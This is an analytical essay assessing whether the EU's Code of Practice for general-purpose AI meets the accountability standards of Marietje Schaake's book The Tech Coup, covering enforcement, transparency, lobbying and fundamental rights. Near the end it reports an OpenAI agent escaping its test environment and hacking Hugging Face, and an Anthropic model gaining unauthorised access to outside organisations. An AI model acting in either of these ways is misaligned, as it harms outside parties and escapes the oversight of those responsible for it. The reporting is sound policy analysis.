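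Her emphasis had shifted since the 2023 interview, in which she wanted global oversight of AI. She now said that the United States was no longer taking part in efforts to govern AI, and that she had still hoped to find allies there when she wrote *The Tech Coup*. She also thought the companies had become more open about changing sides on regulation. She said Sam Altman of OpenAI used to ask for AI regulation and was now happy with an administration that wanted less of it.

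She had accordingly come to favour more European remedies. She called for much larger investments in European technology and for governments to use their purchasing power, including by looking for grounds to cancel existing contracts with American suppliers. European taxpayers, she said, were "feeding the monster that's attacking them". As in her Senate paper, she told those who thought it was too late to become less dependent that nobody can call the attempt a failure before Europe has seriously tried. These proposals go well beyond the Code, whose commitments are the same for providers from any country.

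### De machtscode and after

Schaake returned to AI and democracy in *De machtscode* ("The Power Code"), a 144-page Dutch pamphlet published on 17 April 2026 (Schaake, 2026). It examines what its subtitle calls the invisible conflict of interests behind AI. According to the publisher's description, people have never adopted a technology so quickly or invested so much in one, and each use of AI in schools, the army or government hands over more democratic control. Schaake sets out why and how Europe and the Netherlands should find a political answer. The pamphlet returns to the concern she expressed in 2023, but with more emphasis on who gains from the technology and on what Europe in particular should do.

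Two weeks later she was a guest on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. According to the episode's summary (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026), she believes that, without urgent intervention, the "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law. "Code" here means software, and neither the podcast's summary nor the pamphlet's description mentions the Code of Practice.

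## Does the Code meet the standard of accountability set in The Tech Coup?

The Code partly meets the standard. The companies behind the most capable AI models now have legal duties in the EU and answer to a regulator that can fine them, which is much of what Schaake asks for in *The Tech Coup*. But the companies still assess the risks of their own models, mostly out of public view, and they had better access to the chairs during the drafting than any other participants.

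### The argument of the book

*The Tech Coup* came out in English on 24 September 2024, six days before the AI Office announced Schaake's appointment. The "coup" of the title is a gradual shift of power from democratic governments to technology companies. Schaake argues that companies have taken over state functions without the checks that bind public bodies, and that law should put elected governments back in charge.

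One case Schaake discussed in *The Tech Coup*, an interview with Stanford HAI, is Pegasus, spyware from NSO Group. A buyer with enough money can use it to break into the phone of a judge, a journalist or a political opponent, which used to take an intelligence service. Another is Elon Musk deciding who in Ukraine could use his Starlink satellite internet service. She also described part-time Dutch councillors who had to decide whether to allow huge data centres while facing billion-dollar companies and their lawyers, consultants and PR firms.

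Her main proposal is a "public accountability extension", under which a company that works for a government would be as accountable as the government itself. Police who are barred from hacking a suspect's phone, for example, could no longer avoid the rule by hiring a company to do it. She also wants parliaments to have their own technology experts, much as they have their own lawyers, so that they depend less on lobbyists. She thinks authorities should apply the EU's precautionary principle to AI by pausing to assess a new technology's effects on society before companies deploy it widely.

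The reviewer for the Stanford Social Innovation Review liked the accountability extension but thought Schaake had little advice on how to win political support for regulation, especially in the United States. The reviewer also complained that she blames governments but not the people who vote for them. In her interviews, she answers the first criticism better than the second. She told Stanford HAI that Congress had no majority for the laws many Americans want, and suggested pressing state legislatures instead. In *Resisting the Tech Coup* (Hendrix, 2024), another interview about the book, she added that foreigners often underestimate what American courts and federal agencies can do. These are ways to work around the missing majority, not to build one. She also said individual users are far weaker than the companies, which is a reason not to blame them as consumers but doesn't excuse them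 as voters.

Europe had the political support, but she told Hendrix that very few of the EU's recent technology laws dealt directly with companies' power. She considered the laws, including the AI Act, steps in the right direction and thought it would take five to ten years to know whether they had worked. She also wanted laws to set out principles and leave more discretion to the authorities, because detailed rules are out of date by the time they take effect. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is fairly close to that idea, since it sets broad duties and leaves the detail to a code that is easier to revise.

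### Five tests

Schaake does not appear to have compared the Code with her book in public. The tests below are an interpretation of the book and her interviews about it, and she might choose different ones:

- Are the rules binding, and can a public authority enforce them?
- Can the public see what the companies are doing?
- Do independent people check what the companies report?
- Are there limits on companies' influence over the rules?
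- Do the rules protect democracy and fundamental rights?

The accountability extension isn't on the list because it concerns companies that work for governments, and a provider's duties under the Code don't depend on who its customers are.

### Binding rules

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must still meet their duties under the AI Act. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents from a provider, get access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. These powers also apply to companies that refuse to sign, so the Code does well on this test.

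However, the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code itself, only for breaking the Act. Governance measures such as the "healthy risk culture" promised in Commitment 8 are therefore only as enforceable as the general duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Fines also don't compensate the people a model harms. Schaake told Hendrix that citizens pay for the risks companies take, for instance when the state has to retrain or support workers who lose their jobs to AI. The Code gives nobody a right to compensation. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped consumers claim it, but the Commission dropped the proposal while the chairs were still drafting the Code.

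### What outsiders can see and check

Schaake's list of things the public can't see inside technology companies included "the risk assessments that these companies make themselves". Companies still make these assessments themselves under the Code. A signatory decides which systemic risks its model poses, how much risk is acceptable and whether the model stays within that limit. But it must now explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can demand more.

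The public gets much less. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary. The technical documentation goes to the authorities rather than the public, and IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* notes that the authorities have to request it and give a legal basis. It includes a model's known or estimated energy consumption, the kind of figure Schaake wants companies to disclose. Even the training-content summaries that the Act requires were often sketchy or missing in August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

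The Code does better on independent scrutiny but still falls short of the book's standard. It makes outside evaluation of new models the default, with the exceptions that the chairs negotiated. But the company picks the evaluator, whereas Schaake recommends an independent board of experts to assess new technology. The AI Office can partly fill that gap because it can evaluate models itself. It also has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

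The Code also doesn't require the pause that Schaake wants. A company must assess its model before launch, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone to agree with the result. The Tech Coup also proposes that companies confidentially tell the authorities about planned products that lack a sufficient research base. The framework and the Model Report come fairly close to this, but the full report can arrive after the launch.

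### Companies' influence on the text

Schaake recommends that independent experts, rather than lobbyists, inform lawmakers. The Code's drafting followed this recommendation unusually well, since thirteen unpaid experts wrote the text themselves, but companies had better access to them than anyone else did.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. According to the report, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees to the provider workshops. The 350 or so organisations that were not invited were limited to crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered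 the top ten. There was no chat, and participants could not unmute themselves. Insiders told the two groups that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they were told to expect only minor changes.

Google took the opposite view and complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber the developers, but a private workshop with the authors gives more influence than one question among hundreds.

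The most striking finding is that Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft made that change. This is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it, because the chairs had many other comments to consider and can't disclose what persuaded them. The investigation came out before the final text, so it can't show how much the companies influenced that version.

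The two groups also objected to Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large AI companies, and CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Schaake's own work for CEPS predates this contract by several years. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. A professor of public management told the groups that such ties were not illegal but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

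Complaints about access continued after the third draft. Days before the Code's publication, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process.

One of the Code's own chairs, a copyright lawyer, has since defended the provider workshops. Article 56 of the AI Act invites providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". Like the AI Office, he noted that the Code was addressed to providers, and added that they know best how their models work. The chairs were also free to meet anyone else who asked. These are good reasons to listen to companies at length, and a code that no company signed would have achieved little, but they don't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes. By the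 book's standard, the process fails this test, even though independent experts drafted the Code.

The same chair concluded that it is unclear who is accountable for the Code itself. Nobody controlled all three of drafting, signing and approval, and there was no formal vote. He thought the text must already have reflected everyone's red lines by 10 July, since signing and approval took only three weeks. This is awkward for a code meant to make companies accountable. A citizen who thinks the whistleblower protection is too weak, for example, has no obvious person to blame.

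### Democracy and fundamental rights

In the second draft, the chairs put some risks into a weaker, optional category. After the third draft added large-scale discrimination to that category, the AI Act's negotiators sent Virkkunen their letter of protest in March 2025. Five serving MEPs signed it, along with two former MEPs and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states as a Spanish minister. They wrote that making these risks voluntary was "never the intention" of their deal.

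They argued that the drafters had confused two legal questions. A model's capabilities help decide whether the rules on systemic risk cover it. Once a model is covered, its provider must deal with all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and society as a whole. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that ignored this.

The final text meets them about halfway. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also consider a broader range of risks, including those to fundamental rights, non-discrimination and democratic processes, determine which are systemic for its model, and treat those the same way as the four. Considering discrimination is therefore no longer optional, but a company can still conclude that its own model doesn't pose a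 systemic risk of it.

Leading MEPs accepted the final Code, describing it as "a compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying and little time. That seems fair, although the Code relies heavily on each company's own judgement to protect rights, which Schaake objects to elsewhere.

### Signatures and enforcement

Twenty-six companies initially signed the Code, a few more than the Commission's page now lists. Because xAI signed only one chapter, it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, still had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Signatories have had a taskforce since 2026, which presumably gives them another regular channel to the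 AI Office.

The enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the US government had pressed the Commission in April 2025 to pause the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

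Staffing may limit those powers more than the law does. Schaake told Hendrix in 2024 that the AI Office was having "a bit of a rocky road" in recruiting skilled people. A Commission official told Soares that by July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more. The office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended.

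The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

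Two incidents from that summer soon became the first test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, the MEP who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

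In September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

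The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Both companies have signed the Code, so these questions also test whether the systems they promised work in practice. No fine under the rules for general-purpose models was publicly known by early December 2026.

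The investigation may run into a legal obstacle. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts model testing outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether an agent's escape from a closed test counts as real-world testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could struggle to penalise a company for damage its model does before release, even if the company has signed the Code.
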